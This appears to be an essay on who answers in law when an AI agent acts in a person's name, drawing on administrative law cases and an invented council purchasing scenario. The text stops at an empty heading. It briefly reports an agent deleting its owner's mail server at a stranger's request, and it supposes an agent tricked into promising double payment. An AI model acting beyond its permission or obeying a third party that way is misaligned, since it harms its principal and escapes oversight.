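# Who answers when an AI agent acts under a person's authority

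## What it means to hold authority without using it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools such as email, payment or file systems. Companies, public bodies and individuals use AI agents to buy goods, answer letters, approve claims and delete records. The agent usually acts in the name of a person or body, called the principal. Often the principal did not choose the particular act and learned of it only afterwards, if at all. When the act causes a loss, or goes beyond what the principal had power to do, someone has to work out who answers for it.

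Two other parties are usually involved. The developer builds the AI model or the agent product. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use and decides what it can access. The deployer may be the principal or the principal's employer. Lawyers also use "agent" in an older sense, for a person or company that can act for another, as an auctioneer does for a seller. The term "legal agent" covers only these people and companies, not AI agents.

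Public bodies faced a version of this problem long before software existed. Ministers and councils hold far more powers than they can use themselves, so deputies, clerks and committees do much of the work. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, therefore has tests for whether the right person made a decision.

### How an AI agent acts for someone

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop. A user states a goal and the model produces a plan. The model then calls a tool by writing a request that ordinary software carries out. It uses the result to adjust the plan and makes another call, repeating this until the task ends or the agent stops to ask the user something.

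In Anthropic's example, an agent files expenses from photographs of a user's business trip receipts. It transcribes each receipt, identifies the amount and vendor, categorizes the expense and submits it through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent doesn't know the cap, so it may ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. With the user's consent, it reads the policy and continues. The user states one goal and answers one question, and the agent does the rest, including choosing a category for each expense.

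Four components shape what the agent does: the model, the tools, the environment it runs in, and the instructions and guardrails around the model, which Anthropic calls the harness. Different people may control each one. A developer trains the model, an employer's IT department connects the expense system, and the user decides which actions need approval.

AI agents vary a good deal in how much they involve the user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to work from a high-level goal, make at least three tool calls without help and be able to change things on a computer. The index places agents on a five-step scale according to the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Six of the 30, all business platforms, could start work when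 an event such as a new email occurred and finish the task with no human involvement. HubSpot's Breeze, a business product, requires approval by default when a customer sets up an agent, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

### A purchasing officer and 400 orders

In an invented case, a town council employs a purchasing officer who may personally approve contracts up to £5,000. Spending above £50,000 with one supplier needs a committee's approval. The council has deployed an AI agent that reads stock levels and quotations and proposes 400 orders a week in the officer's name. Under its own policy, the council must also consider hardship requests from small suppliers, such as a request for early payment from a firm that cannot pay its wages.

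If every order ran up to the officer's limit, a week's orders would come to £2 million. Most would presumably be for much less.

### Three things that "authority" covers

People who discuss AI agents use "authority" to mean at least three different things, and switching between these meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

Technical access is what the connected systems let the agent do. If the agent's login to the council's purchasing system has no spending cap, the agent can place an order for £20,000, whatever anyone intended.

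Another is permission, which is what the principal has allowed. The grant is the act of giving permission, together with its limits. Anthropic's products let users mark each kind of action as always allowed, subject to approval, or blocked. An agent might read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. Such a setting builds the permission into the access. A written instruction is weaker. If the officer tells the agent to spend no more than £1,000 on furniture, and the purchasing system has no matching cap, the limit holds only as long as the model follows the instruction.

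The last is legal power, or what the law empowers the principal to do. The officer's power stops at £5,000 per contract. Neither a generous instruction from her nor a software setting can change that limit.

An agent can have any combination of access, permission and legal power. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent with access but no permission deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else asked it to, without the owner's knowledge. The paper leaves open whether the owner, the person who made the request or the deploying organisation should answer for it. In the council, an agent can have both access and permission but lack legal power. Ten orders of £5,000 to one supplier bring the total to £50,000, and an eleventh needs the committee's approval. An agent that compares each order with the officer's limit, but never adds the orders up, will propose the eleventh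 like the rest.

A person can also have the power to act and give an agent permission to use it, yet still meet an obstacle. *Delegation Rights* (2026) considers whether the holder of an online account may use an AI agent to exercise rights she already has, and finds that the law is unsettled. Staufer and colleagues record that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity maintains that an assistant fetching content for a user works just as a human assistant would.

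### When authority is only nominal

A person exercises authority by reaching a conclusion about the matter being decided. An officer who reads an agent's proposed order for 40 chairs and considers whether the library needs 40 chairs is exercising her authority, even if she agrees with the agent. If she approves the week's list of proposed orders on Friday afternoon without reading it, her authority is only nominal, because someone or something else decides how it is used.

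Regulators know that volume makes this likely. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm regulator, insists in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that humans remain accountable, but concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". Both statements seem right, and together they describe the officer's position fairly well. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that once nobody checks the critical step, it becomes unclear who exercised judgement, who had authority and who is accountable. They think the law should focus less on whether a human is nominally in the loop and more on who delegated authority to the system.

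If the officer did not decide, perhaps somebody else did earlier. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) argues that the real judgements in such systems are the choices of objectives, data and trade-offs, which designers and purchasers make long before an official sees any output. He calls it an "oversight fallacy" to focus accountability on the visible results and ignore that earlier delegation. On this account, whoever weighted price above delivery time in the council's agent had more to do with the choice of supplier than the officer whose name is on the order. Santoro's main illustration is a hypothetical city, so he shows how this could happen but gives little evidence of how often it does. His point that a public body hands over authority when it signs the procurement contract still applies directly to the council, whose officer may have had no part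 in buying the agent.

Suppose the agent orders £4,800 of the wrong grade of road salt. The officer says she never looked at the order. The council, as deployer, says it bought a purchasing product and could not inspect the model. The developer says it could not have known how the council would configure the product. Nobody can sue the software, because AI systems have no legal personality, as *AI and the Law* (2025) points out. That paper is by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms.

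Both of those last excuses may be true. Staufer and colleagues describe the agents that businesses build on such platforms as a "joint product" of the platform and the business user, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributed. The chain is often longer. The Law Commission lists data suppliers, model developers, firms that adapt a model, software companies, sellers and end users, possibly in several countries, and says that the duties each owes are currently unclear. It warns of "liability gaps", in which no person is liable for harm from an AI system, but adds that they will not necessarily appear.

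People outside the arrangement are in a worse position than any of these parties. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the items it studied, but the people affected were rarely notified or given an identifier for the action or a way to challenge it. The person who needs a remedy is often not the person who granted permission. If the agent filed a small supplier's hardship request as routine correspondence, the supplier would not know whom to ask.

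### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have discussed a related problem since *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argued that responsibility requires control, meaning that a person is responsible for an action only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a signal delay of 20 minutes, and it falls into a hole. We do not blame the technician. Matthias then imagines a vehicle that learns from the terrain it has crossed and steers itself into the hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle chose its path using data it gathered after landing. Nobody had enough control to be responsible, and Matthias calls the growing class of such cases the responsibility gap.

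English lawyers have been less troubled by this. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, in July 2026. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that in the real world there is "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose", and that this decision is usually the cause of the harm. Matthias partly anticipates this reply when he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without a proper warning. Lavy acknowledges that his answer doesn't resolve every case, because harm may follow even when deployment was perfectly reasonable.

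The purchasing officer could have opened the order and rejected it, so her case differs from that of the Mars vehicle. Matthias's gap arises where nobody could control the outcome. Under nominal authority, somebody had that power and did not use it, sometimes through idleness and sometimes because 400 orders a week left no time. Treating nominal authority as a case of Matthias's gap puts too little blame on the officer and on the council that gave her the workload. The opposite mistake is to put all the blame on her because she is the nearest identifiable person, which writers on automation call a moral crumple zone.

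### What administrative law can lend, and where it fits badly

A court reviewing a public decision asks whether the person Parliament empowered made the decision, and made it properly. This is closer to the question of who answers for an AI agent than the question in a negligence claim, which is whose carelessness caused a loss. Parliament usually names a minister, an officer or a council in the statute that creates the power, so the court knows who held the power. Judges have also had to decide when a subordinate may act in the office-holder's name. Under the Carltona principle, for example, civil servants may use a minister's powers.

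Other rules concern how the decision-maker reasoned. As the Law Commission summarises them, a public body must follow the right procedure, avoid bias, weigh every relevant consideration and no irrelevant one, and reach a reasonable or proportionate result. An official deciding on a spousal visa, for example, must consider the couple's relationship and ignore the applicant's hair colour. A court can ask a human official what she took into account, but there may be no reliable way to find out which factors affected an AI system's decision. The Commission sees the same difficulty when a human official bases a decision partly on the system's output.

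These rules raise fairly definite questions in the council's case. Did the officer personally approve the road salt, as required? Should the eleventh order have gone to the committee? Did anyone consider the supplier's hardship request? Nobody has to explain how the model works to answer them, which is a large practical advantage.

The comparison with administrative law is limited, partly because courts developed its tests for people and public law is still unsettled on automation. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) observes that public law evolved to hold human officials to account, and that it remains unclear whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. The Commission calls a coherent framework for such decisions arguably the most significant current challenge in public law, and has taken on a project to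 develop one. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) announced a review there and noted that the country has no overarching law on the subject.

A second difficulty is that administrative law mostly settles whether an act is valid. In the Law Commission's comparison, a company that negligently causes harm faces a lawsuit, while a public authority that acts without power may see its decision overturned. A ruling that the officer never validly approved the road salt does not settle whether the council, the supplier or the developer bears the £4,800. That is a question for private law, but the Taskforce's statement does not fully cover a council with an AI purchasing agent. Whittaker, a member of the Taskforce's expert group, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement excludes issues arising from the use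 of AI by public authorities. The statement does confirm that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system in the way that an employer is for an employee's wrongs, though an employer can be liable when an employee acts wrongfully while using one.

The most serious mismatch concerns private people, who may usually delegate as they like. The Law Commission gives the example of a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday, and the agent picks the destination, searches for accommodation and books the flights. The person wrongs nobody by taking no further interest. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that in the law of agency, what a legal agent does on the principal's instructions binds the principal, even if the principal never thought about the details. A rule against adopting someone else's choice without reading it would make little sense for this kind of private delegation.

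Private law has exceptions. A lawyer must not mislead the court, and remains responsible for every case cited in a written argument, whatever software drafted it. Whittaker mentions duties that a person cannot escape by blaming someone else, such as the duty an NHS trust owes its patients. The public-law tests seem to apply best in situations like these, where someone else is entitled to the principal's own care or judgement. An employer can be entitled to it too. If a private company caps each of its buyers at £5,000 and expects the buyer to look at each order personally, it has much the same reason as the council to ask whether the buyer did.

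## Who may pass a power on, and to whom

When Parliament gives a power to a named person or body, they must normally use it themselves. Handing it to somebody else without permission is unlawful delegation, and the recipient's decisions usually have no legal effect. *Delegation of Functions* (Hutchings, 2016) gives two reasons for this rule, both of which apply even if the recipient is competent. First, formal decision-makers work under public controls. A council committee, for example, has to give the public access to its meetings, agendas and minutes, while an informal group of councillors does not. Second, Parliament chose this person or body to make the decision and expects them to think about the matter.

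### The port manager and the dockers

In the best-known English case, *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the Court of Appeal declared the suspensions of fourteen lightermen unlawful because the port manager who imposed them had no power to do so. The lightermen, who carried cargo on the Thames in barges, had refused orders in April 1950 to load raw sugar outside their customary hours. Their employer reported them, and the port manager, a Mr Hogger, suspended them for seven days without pay.

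A government order of 1947 set up a National Dock Labour Board and required it to delegate as many functions as it suitably could to local boards, on which workers and employers had equal numbers. Each local board could suspend or dismiss a docker, but nothing in the order let it delegate discipline further. A wartime order had allowed the port manager to suspend men himself, and the London board continued the practice. One member proposed that pairs of board members handle discipline, because officials should not hold that power. The chairman thought it impracticable for the board to do everything itself, and the board let Hogger impose every punishment short of summary dismissal.

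So the scheme required the first delegation but did not allow the second. The trial judge had accepted that the board could not possibly consider some 2,000 cases a year. On appeal, Lord Justice Singleton said that too much work did not justify delegating. Lord Justice Denning doubted that there was too much work, because the board could fix its quorum at two, one member from each side, and each pair would probably need to sit for only one day in its week. He also held that a body can rarely delegate a judicial function, such as deciding whether a man is guilty of misconduct, and that it needs express or necessarily implied permission to do so. The board also could not adopt Hogger's decisions afterwards, because it could not have authorised them beforehand.

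Nobody questioned Hogger's good faith, and the men's counsel eventually conceded that they had refused lawful orders. The men may well have deserved their suspensions, but the suspensions were still void.

A few years later the House of Lords applied the rule to a recipient much closer to the board. In *Vine v National Dock Labour Board* (1957), a local board had left a docker's dismissal to a disciplinary committee. The Lords held that the committee had no power to dismiss him, that the dismissal was a nullity and that he was entitled to damages. Unlike Denning's pair of members, who as a quorum were still the board, the committee was a separate body, and the order had given it no power.

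Courts more readily allow the delegation of powers that are not judicial. Hutchings lists the factors that a judge in a 2014 case drew from earlier ones, after the Conservators of the River Cam had let their river manager prosecute people under the by-laws. The factors are whether the power is judicial or disciplinary, whether its holder has it because of personal qualifications, whether the decision is final, whether the holder heads a hierarchy and whether delegation is inevitable. The Conservators met only quarterly and a court would hear each prosecution, so they could leave individual cases to the manager, but they had to settle broad policy themselves. On these factors, a council could easily delegate a choice between two brands of printer paper. It would be harder to justify delegating the decision on a small supplier's hardship request, at least if nobody reviews it.

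### When officials act as the minister

Under the Carltona principle, a decision made by a responsible official under a minister's authority is in law the minister's own. The principle comes from *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), in which a senior official had requisitioned a company's factory under wartime regulations. The company argued that one of the commissioners, in practice the minister, should have decided, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Greene said that ministers' functions were so "multifarious" that no minister could attend to them all, and that responsible officials normally used the powers under the minister's authority. The minister would answer to Parliament for the official's decision, and also for giving important work to someone too junior.

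Lawyers avoid calling this delegation. Illingworth (2020), in the Bar Council's *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*, explains that the official acts as the minister's "alter ego", so the power never leaves the minister. A minister may therefore act lawfully while holding purely nominal authority, and the requisition is his even if he has never heard of the factory.

Before an official can exercise a minister's power, the courts require that the statute leave room for officials to act and that the official be senior enough for the power in question. In *Oladehinde* (1991), the House of Lords let immigration inspectors issue notices of intention to deport on the Home Secretary's behalf. Casale (2021), in *Around the Black Box*, notes that the two inspectors had 22 and 24 years' experience. There must also be a close line of responsibility between the official and the minister. Casale's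 example is *Bourgass* (2015), in which prison authorities had kept prisoners in prolonged solitary confinement. Segregation beyond 72 hours needed the Secretary of State's authority, so that somebody independent of the prison would review the case, and the Supreme Court refused to treat the prison authorities as the Secretary of State.

Carltona also assumes that the official decides. The minister need not think about the factory because an assistant secretary has thought about it. If the assistant secretary had signed a pile of requisitions unread, it is hard to see how the principle would help, since it lets an official's judgement stand in for the minister's and the official would have made no judgement. The purchasing officer who approves her list unread on Friday afternoon is in the assistant secretary's position rather than the minister's.

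### Powers that a minister must use personally

In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial in Northern Ireland. Adams tried to escape twice and received prison sentences for both attempts. In 2009 he learned of a 1974 legal opinion, released under the 30-year rule for government papers, which concluded that a court would probably require the Secretary of State to have considered each detention order personally. In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that this was required and quashed the convictions.

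Lord Kerr relied mainly on the wording. One paragraph of the legislation let the Secretary of State make a detention order where it appeared "to the Secretary of State" that a person was involved in terrorism. A separate paragraph let junior ministers sign an order "of the Secretary of State". He thought the separation was deliberate, so that junior ministers could sign an order but only the Secretary of State could decide to make one. The power was also momentous because it allowed potentially indefinite detention without trial. Making each decision personally would not have overwhelmed the minister, since Merlyn Rees, who took over the post in 1974, considered every order himself.

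Workload justified the officials in *Carltona* but was no excuse in *Barnard*, and in *Adams* its absence counted against the government. The best way to reconcile these cases is probably to treat workload as evidence of what Parliament intended. If Parliament creates a power that one person plainly cannot use alone, it presumably expects others to help. Mere inconvenience to the body holding the power does not support the same inference. The town council would struggle to rely on 400 orders a week as a justification if it chose to send them all to one officer.

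*Adams* unsettled government lawyers because of what Lord Kerr added about Carltona generally. Four years earlier, Hutchings had described a presumption that officials could use ministers' powers. Lord Kerr's provisional view was that no such presumption exists, and that courts should look at the legislative framework, the language and the gravity of the consequences. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* warned that the government's general understanding might need reconsidering. Illingworth objects that an official with an urgent file cannot tell in advance whether a court will think the matter grave enough to need the minister's own decision, so more decisions will be referred upwards and people will wait longer for them. Ekins and Laws, in *Reversing the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*, urged Parliament to intervene. They had earlier pointed to statutes that expressly limit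 who may act for a minister, which would be unnecessary if Carltona did not apply by default.

The government sided with the critics. In UK Parliament's *The Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), a written ministerial statement, it called the court's interpretation erroneous and argued that the Secretary of State would have made the same decisions on the same material. Two clauses of the bill would treat a junior minister's detention order as having always been the Secretary of State's. Parliament had already tried to validate the orders in a 2023 Act, but the High Court in Belfast found those provisions incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, according to The Irish Times' *New UK legislation moves to block payouts to Gerry Adams* (2025). The new bill has passed its second reading in the House of Lords, as reported in The Irish Times' *Troubles legislation passes second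 reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment* (2026). Even if the bill becomes law, these clauses concern the old detention orders, so Lord Kerr's provisional doubts about a general presumption would remain.

The Australian case of *Davis v Minister for Immigration* (2023) is closer to what AI agents do, because it concerned filtering requests. Daly sets out the facts in *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law*. Under section 351 of the Migration Act, the minister could replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant if he thought this was in the public interest. He had to use the power personally, but had no duty to consider any request. Two people asked him to use it. Junior officials, following his written guidelines, concluded that neither case was unique or exceptional and closed the files without passing the requests to him.

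Six of the seven judges held that this was unlawful. If only the minister may use a power, only the minister may decide on the merits not to use it. By asking officials whether a case was exceptional, he had in substance asked them to assess the public interest for him. The judges accepted that he could have asked officials to sort requests by objective criteria. Justice Steward dissented and thought the guidelines were a sensible way to process requests.

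The council's AI agent could easily do what those officials did. If it passes on only the suppliers' hardship requests that it rates as serious, it refuses the rest without a human seeing them. The objection would be much weaker if the agent set aside only letters from firms the council had already paid in full. *Davis* depended on a statute's unusually strict wording, so it doesn't outlaw filtering in general. But where a person must decide personally, *Davis* is a good reason to examine the filter as closely as the final approval.

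### Subordinates and outsiders

American federal law draws a sharper line according to who receives the power. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to decide which parts of the established telephone companies' networks rivals could lease, based on whether those rivals would be "impaired" without access. It left much of that decision to state regulators. In *U.S. Telecom Association v FCC* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the FCC could not do this.

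The court presumed that an agency may pass decisions to its own subordinates unless Congress has indicated otherwise, but may pass them to outsiders only with affirmative evidence that Congress allowed it. State regulators counted as outsiders, even though they were public bodies with expertise. The agency remains clearly responsible for what its subordinates decide, whereas responsibility is less clear when an outsider decides, and the outsider may not share the agency's aims.

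The court accepted that an agency may still ask outsiders to gather facts or give advice, or make another body's approval a reasonable condition of its own approval. But the agency cannot rubber-stamp an outsider's conclusion and call it advice, even if it vaguely claims to have kept the final decision for itself.

This gives the council a workable way to sort tasks. An agent that collects five quotations for road salt gathers facts, and one that ranks them gives advice. If the top-ranked order goes out without anybody considering it, the agent has done more than advise. The categories overlap, because an agent that collects only five quotations has already excluded every other supplier.

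### Whether software can stand in for an official

Some lawyers think the doctrine has little to do with software. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2017) compares machine learning to other machines that responsible officials use, such as the instruments governments have long used for weights and measures. According to Casale, the American scholars Coglianese and Lehr accept that handing work to algorithms resembles delegation. They expect courts to treat it differently because machines have no interests of their own, humans keep control of the objectives, and algorithms will typically work as measuring tools.

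Casale replies that a system that learns from data can rely on correlations nobody chose, and that officials cannot follow how it reaches a result. She overgeneralises when she argues that such systems keep changing after deployment, since many run unchanged between updates. Her broader point is stronger, because a breathalyser only measures alcohol and others decide the consequences. An AI agent that chooses a supplier and places the order is doing the official's job, which is hard to describe as measurement.

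Casale proposes treating the use of such a system as if the minister had handed the decision to an official under Carltona, and then applying Carltona's limits. Courts could ask how serious the decision is, whether the system is technically good enough, and how much oversight the responsible person keeps. This is attractive because a judge would not need to work out how the system reached its answer before ruling on whether the minister was entitled to use it. Courts might allow software to make minor decisions but not, for example, to produce scores that predict whether someone will reoffend. They would look more closely at the chain of accountability if a private company had sold the system to the department.

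The comparison is weakest for seniority. Casale suggests that consistent output might stand in for an official's years of experience. But a system can be consistently wrong, and a senior official is also someone the minister can question, overrule and discipline.

Illingworth is more doubtful that software could qualify. He reads *Oladehinde* as requiring a minister to hand the decision over consciously, to be able to reasonably accept responsibility for it, and to ensure that the result is fair. All of this is difficult if nobody can explain how the system works. He gives the example of a recruitment tool that is 90% accurate because it is right about every applicant from a majority group and wrong about every applicant from a minority that makes up 10% of the total. A minister who knew only the 90% figure could hardly claim to have satisfied himself that the tool was fair.

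Both essays predate current AI agents, and one of their assumptions is out of date. Casale assumed that learning systems could not express reasoning, and thought that until they could, officials would have to make their own decision in parallel. Today's agents will write a fluent explanation for any purchase, but it is harder to establish whether that explanation gives the actual basis for the choice.

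Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, argues that the rule against delegation was supposed to keep discretion with the proper decision-maker but, shaped by the needs of government in the 1940s, has come to allow a great deal of delegation. He concludes that the rule faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithmic decisions. If he is right, Casale relies heavily on limits that courts have often applied loosely even to people.

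Under current law, an AI agent probably cannot be a Carltona official, because software bears no political or social responsibility. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, observes that public law by default places responsibility for a statutory power on a human being who bears both. The Law Commission regards the lawfulness of automated decisions as unsettled, so a court might disagree.

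The council has even less freedom to delegate than a minister. It relies mainly on express powers to delegate, and section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 lets it act through a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another local authority, but not through software. The purchasing agent can therefore help the officer use her power, but the council cannot give the agent that power.

### Statutes that supply the missing permission

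Parliament can change this by treating a computer's output as an official's decision. Under section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998, a computer may make certain of the Secretary of State's benefit decisions if one of the Secretary of State's officers is responsible for its operation. Australia's Migration Act is more explicit. It lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions under the minister's control, and treats the minister as having made them.

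Such provisions meet the objection that the wrong decision-maker acted. They also avoid the argument, which succeeded in the Australian case of *Pintarich*, that a decision needs a mental element. And they identify a human office that is responsible for what the machine does. But they cover only the decisions the legislature has listed, and it is debatable whether ministers control an AI agent in the way they control a program that applies fixed rules.

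Deeming a computer's output to be a minister's decision also goes further than attributing one person's judgement to another, as the law did in *Carltona*, because it may attribute to the minister a judgement that no person made. A legislature may have good reasons to do that for a simple pension calculation, which requires little judgement, but the case is much weaker for a hardship request.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, offers conditions that a legislature could attach when it gives AI systems a role in governing AI. He models them on the way Congress gives power to expert agencies that it cannot fully understand or supervise. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and must speak very clearly before it hands over questions of major importance. Courts can check that an agency gave its true reasons and considered the evidence,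 even if they cannot judge the technical answer. Agencies must also hear from the people their rules affect. Caputo would apply similar requirements to AI systems and keep some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, for humans or for AI under close human direction. In one of his examples, an AI system does the technical work of setting a risk threshold, which an accountable person then accepts or rejects.

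Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and he answers a different question from the one in *Barnard*. Congress starts with the power and can decide whom to trust with it, while the purchasing officer gets hers from the council. A clear instruction, good records and a chance for suppliers to comment would make her use of an AI agent more sensible, but they would not give her a right to delegate that she otherwise lacks.

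### AI agents that hand work to other agents

An AI agent may itself pass work on. Suppose the council's purchasing agent has to buy cleaning supplies and gives the job to a second agent, run by an online marketplace. The second agent compares sellers, picks one and places the order. The officer knew only about the first agent.

Under an old rule of private law, a person who acts for another may not appoint a substitute without authority. In *De Bussche v Alt* (1878), a shipowner's agents in China used a man in Japan, with the owner's consent, to sell a ship. The man bought it himself at the owner's minimum price and resold it at a large profit, and the Court of Appeal made him hand that profit over to the owner. The court also accepted that consent to a substitute may be implied from the parties' conduct, the custom of the trade or the nature of the business.

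This rule should not apply to every exchange between programs. Software holds no legal power, so it has none to pass on. If the council may lawfully use one program to compare quotations, it can presumably use five, and there is no obvious legal reason why it should matter how they divide the work. The rule is important where a person first gives the work to software and where the work leaves the organisation. At the marketplace, the work reaches another company with its own commercial interests. That company is an outside party, much as the state regulators were in *U.S. Telecom*. Asking the company's agent for prices is fact-gathering, but letting the agent choose the supplier needs a permission that the officer may be unable to give.

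Splitting up the work can also defeat a limit even when all the work stays within the council. If five of the council's agents buy from one supplier and none sees the others' orders, their combined spending can pass the level that requires committee approval without any of them noticing, even if each adds up its own spending. Any restriction on the first agent has to apply to all of them together. A digital credential may record that one agent passed a task to another, but it cannot show that anyone was entitled to allow it.

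A court looking at the cleaning order could therefore begin by asking whether the power could be passed to its recipient and who answers for that recipient. Neither question requires knowing how either agent works. The council could pass its buying power to the officer, and it answers for her. But it had no evident power to pass the choice of supplier to the marketplace, whose managers answer to their own shareholders.

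## Whether anyone made a decision

The right person can hold a power without using it. Suppose the purchasing officer has not delegated her power, but the council's AI agent emails a supplier in her name and promises early payment. If she never thought about early payment, it is unclear whether the council has decided anything. An Australian tax case depended on a very similar question, and the judges split two to one.

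### A letter that nobody read

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million. About $821,000 was tax for four years in which he had not filed on time, and about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer who could cancel interest in the name of a Deputy Commissioner.

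The Federal Court of Australia's trial judgment, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), gives both men's accounts of a telephone call in early December. Celantano noted that he wanted the tax in full "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich recalled Celantano telling him that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". Pintarich asked for that in writing so he could take it to his bank.

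Celantano entered some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system produced a letter that went out before he had read it. The office agreed in the letter to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest got there. Pintarich's bank lent him money relying on the letter, and he paid on the due date. Meanwhile, the office kept sending him statements showing a growing balance. In May 2015 it refused to cancel most of the interest and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. A year later it cancelled part of the interest, and Pintarich went to court, arguing that the letter had already settled the matter.

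On appeal, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with Pintarich that the letter's natural meaning was that the lump sum would clear the whole debt, but they still ruled against him. They held that to cancel the interest an official had to make up his mind to do so and then show it by some outward act, and Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He had unlimited power to cancel it, but thought he couldn't because he believed an internal policy limited him to $75,000. He had decided only to give Pintarich until 30 January to pay.

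Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the letter came out of the office's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had the necessary authority and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it and signs without checking, and who could not later say that he had decided nothing.

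Kerr also thought that his colleagues had taken their test from the wrong kind of case. It came from a refugee appeal in which the applicant's adviser sent in more material after a tribunal member had signed his decision and handed it to staff. Everyone agreed that the member had made up his mind, and the court had to settle only when his decision became final. Kerr preferred a case in which a shire gave one organiser a permit for a beach polo tournament. By doing so, the shire also refused a rival who wanted the same beach on the same day, whether or not anyone had thought about the rival. Kerr expected decisions without human thought to become common, and said that the legal idea of a decision could not stay fixed while technology changed how officials made decisions.

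### Who pays under each test

Under the majority's test, the person who trusted the letter bears the loss. Pintarich still had to pay most of the interest after borrowing to pay what he took to be the full amount. Kerr pointed out that the bank might also suffer, since it might not have lent him the money if it had known about the remaining debt. The test also favours the institution because the best evidence of what an official was thinking usually comes from the official. The majority answered that an institution would normally need evidence before it could disown a letter, and that such cases were "unlikely to arise very often". The second point is hard to accept for an organisation whose AI agent writes hundreds of letters a week.

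Under Kerr's test, the government would have lost most of the interest, although nobody had chosen to give it up. A council could lose more. If someone tricked its agent into emailing a supplier a promise to pay double the price, the supplier might reasonably take the email for a decision. The test has limits that would help institutions in some cases. Kerr would disregard a tax demand from a dog catcher, for example, and he stressed that nothing had put Pintarich on notice of a mistake. He also accepted that a public body can sometimes argue that an apparent decision was invalid and make it again, though the Deputy Commissioner had chosen not to argue this.

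When the letter is unfavourable, the recipient may be better off under the majority's reasoning than under Kerr's. Suppose the council's agent refuses a small supplier's hardship request and no human reads either the request or the reply. On the majority's reasoning, the council has not refused anything, and the supplier can insist that somebody consider the request. On Kerr's, the council has refused the request, and the supplier would have to challenge the refusal.

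In this case, the word "decision" covered two questions. The first was whether Celantano had used his power to cancel the interest, which depends on what he concluded, and the majority probably answered it correctly. The second was whether Pintarich could rely on the letter, which depends on how it looked to him. At the hearing, the judges suggested that he might argue contract, or estoppel, which can stop a party from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on. They then refused to let him, because the Deputy Commissioner would have run the trial differently if Pintarich had raised these arguments earlier. He might have lost anyway, since he would have had to show how relying on the letter had left him worse off, and most of what he paid was tax he already owed. But those arguments suit an outsider's complaint better than a dispute about whether an official had made up his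 mind does.

### What the decision-maker has to consider

If a decision requires only a conclusion, an official might make one by glancing at a file and thinking "yes". The US Supreme Court required more in *Morgan v United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees that agencies at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. The statute entitled the agencies to a "full hearing", but they alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence or the arguments, and had relied on conversations with his staff. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", and the court sent the case back so that the agencies could try to prove their allegation.

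Hughes allowed an examiner to take the evidence and subordinates to sift and analyse it, as long as the Secretary then considered it himself. An AI agent could reasonably do some of that sifting. The officer can weigh a supplier's hardship request from a summary that gives the firm's cash position and the date its wages fall due, but not if all she sees is a recommendation to refuse. *Morgan* depended on the right to a hearing, so it matters more for the hardship request than for 40 library chairs. It is also difficult to enforce, because courts are reluctant to question officials about their reasoning.

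### Signing and deciding

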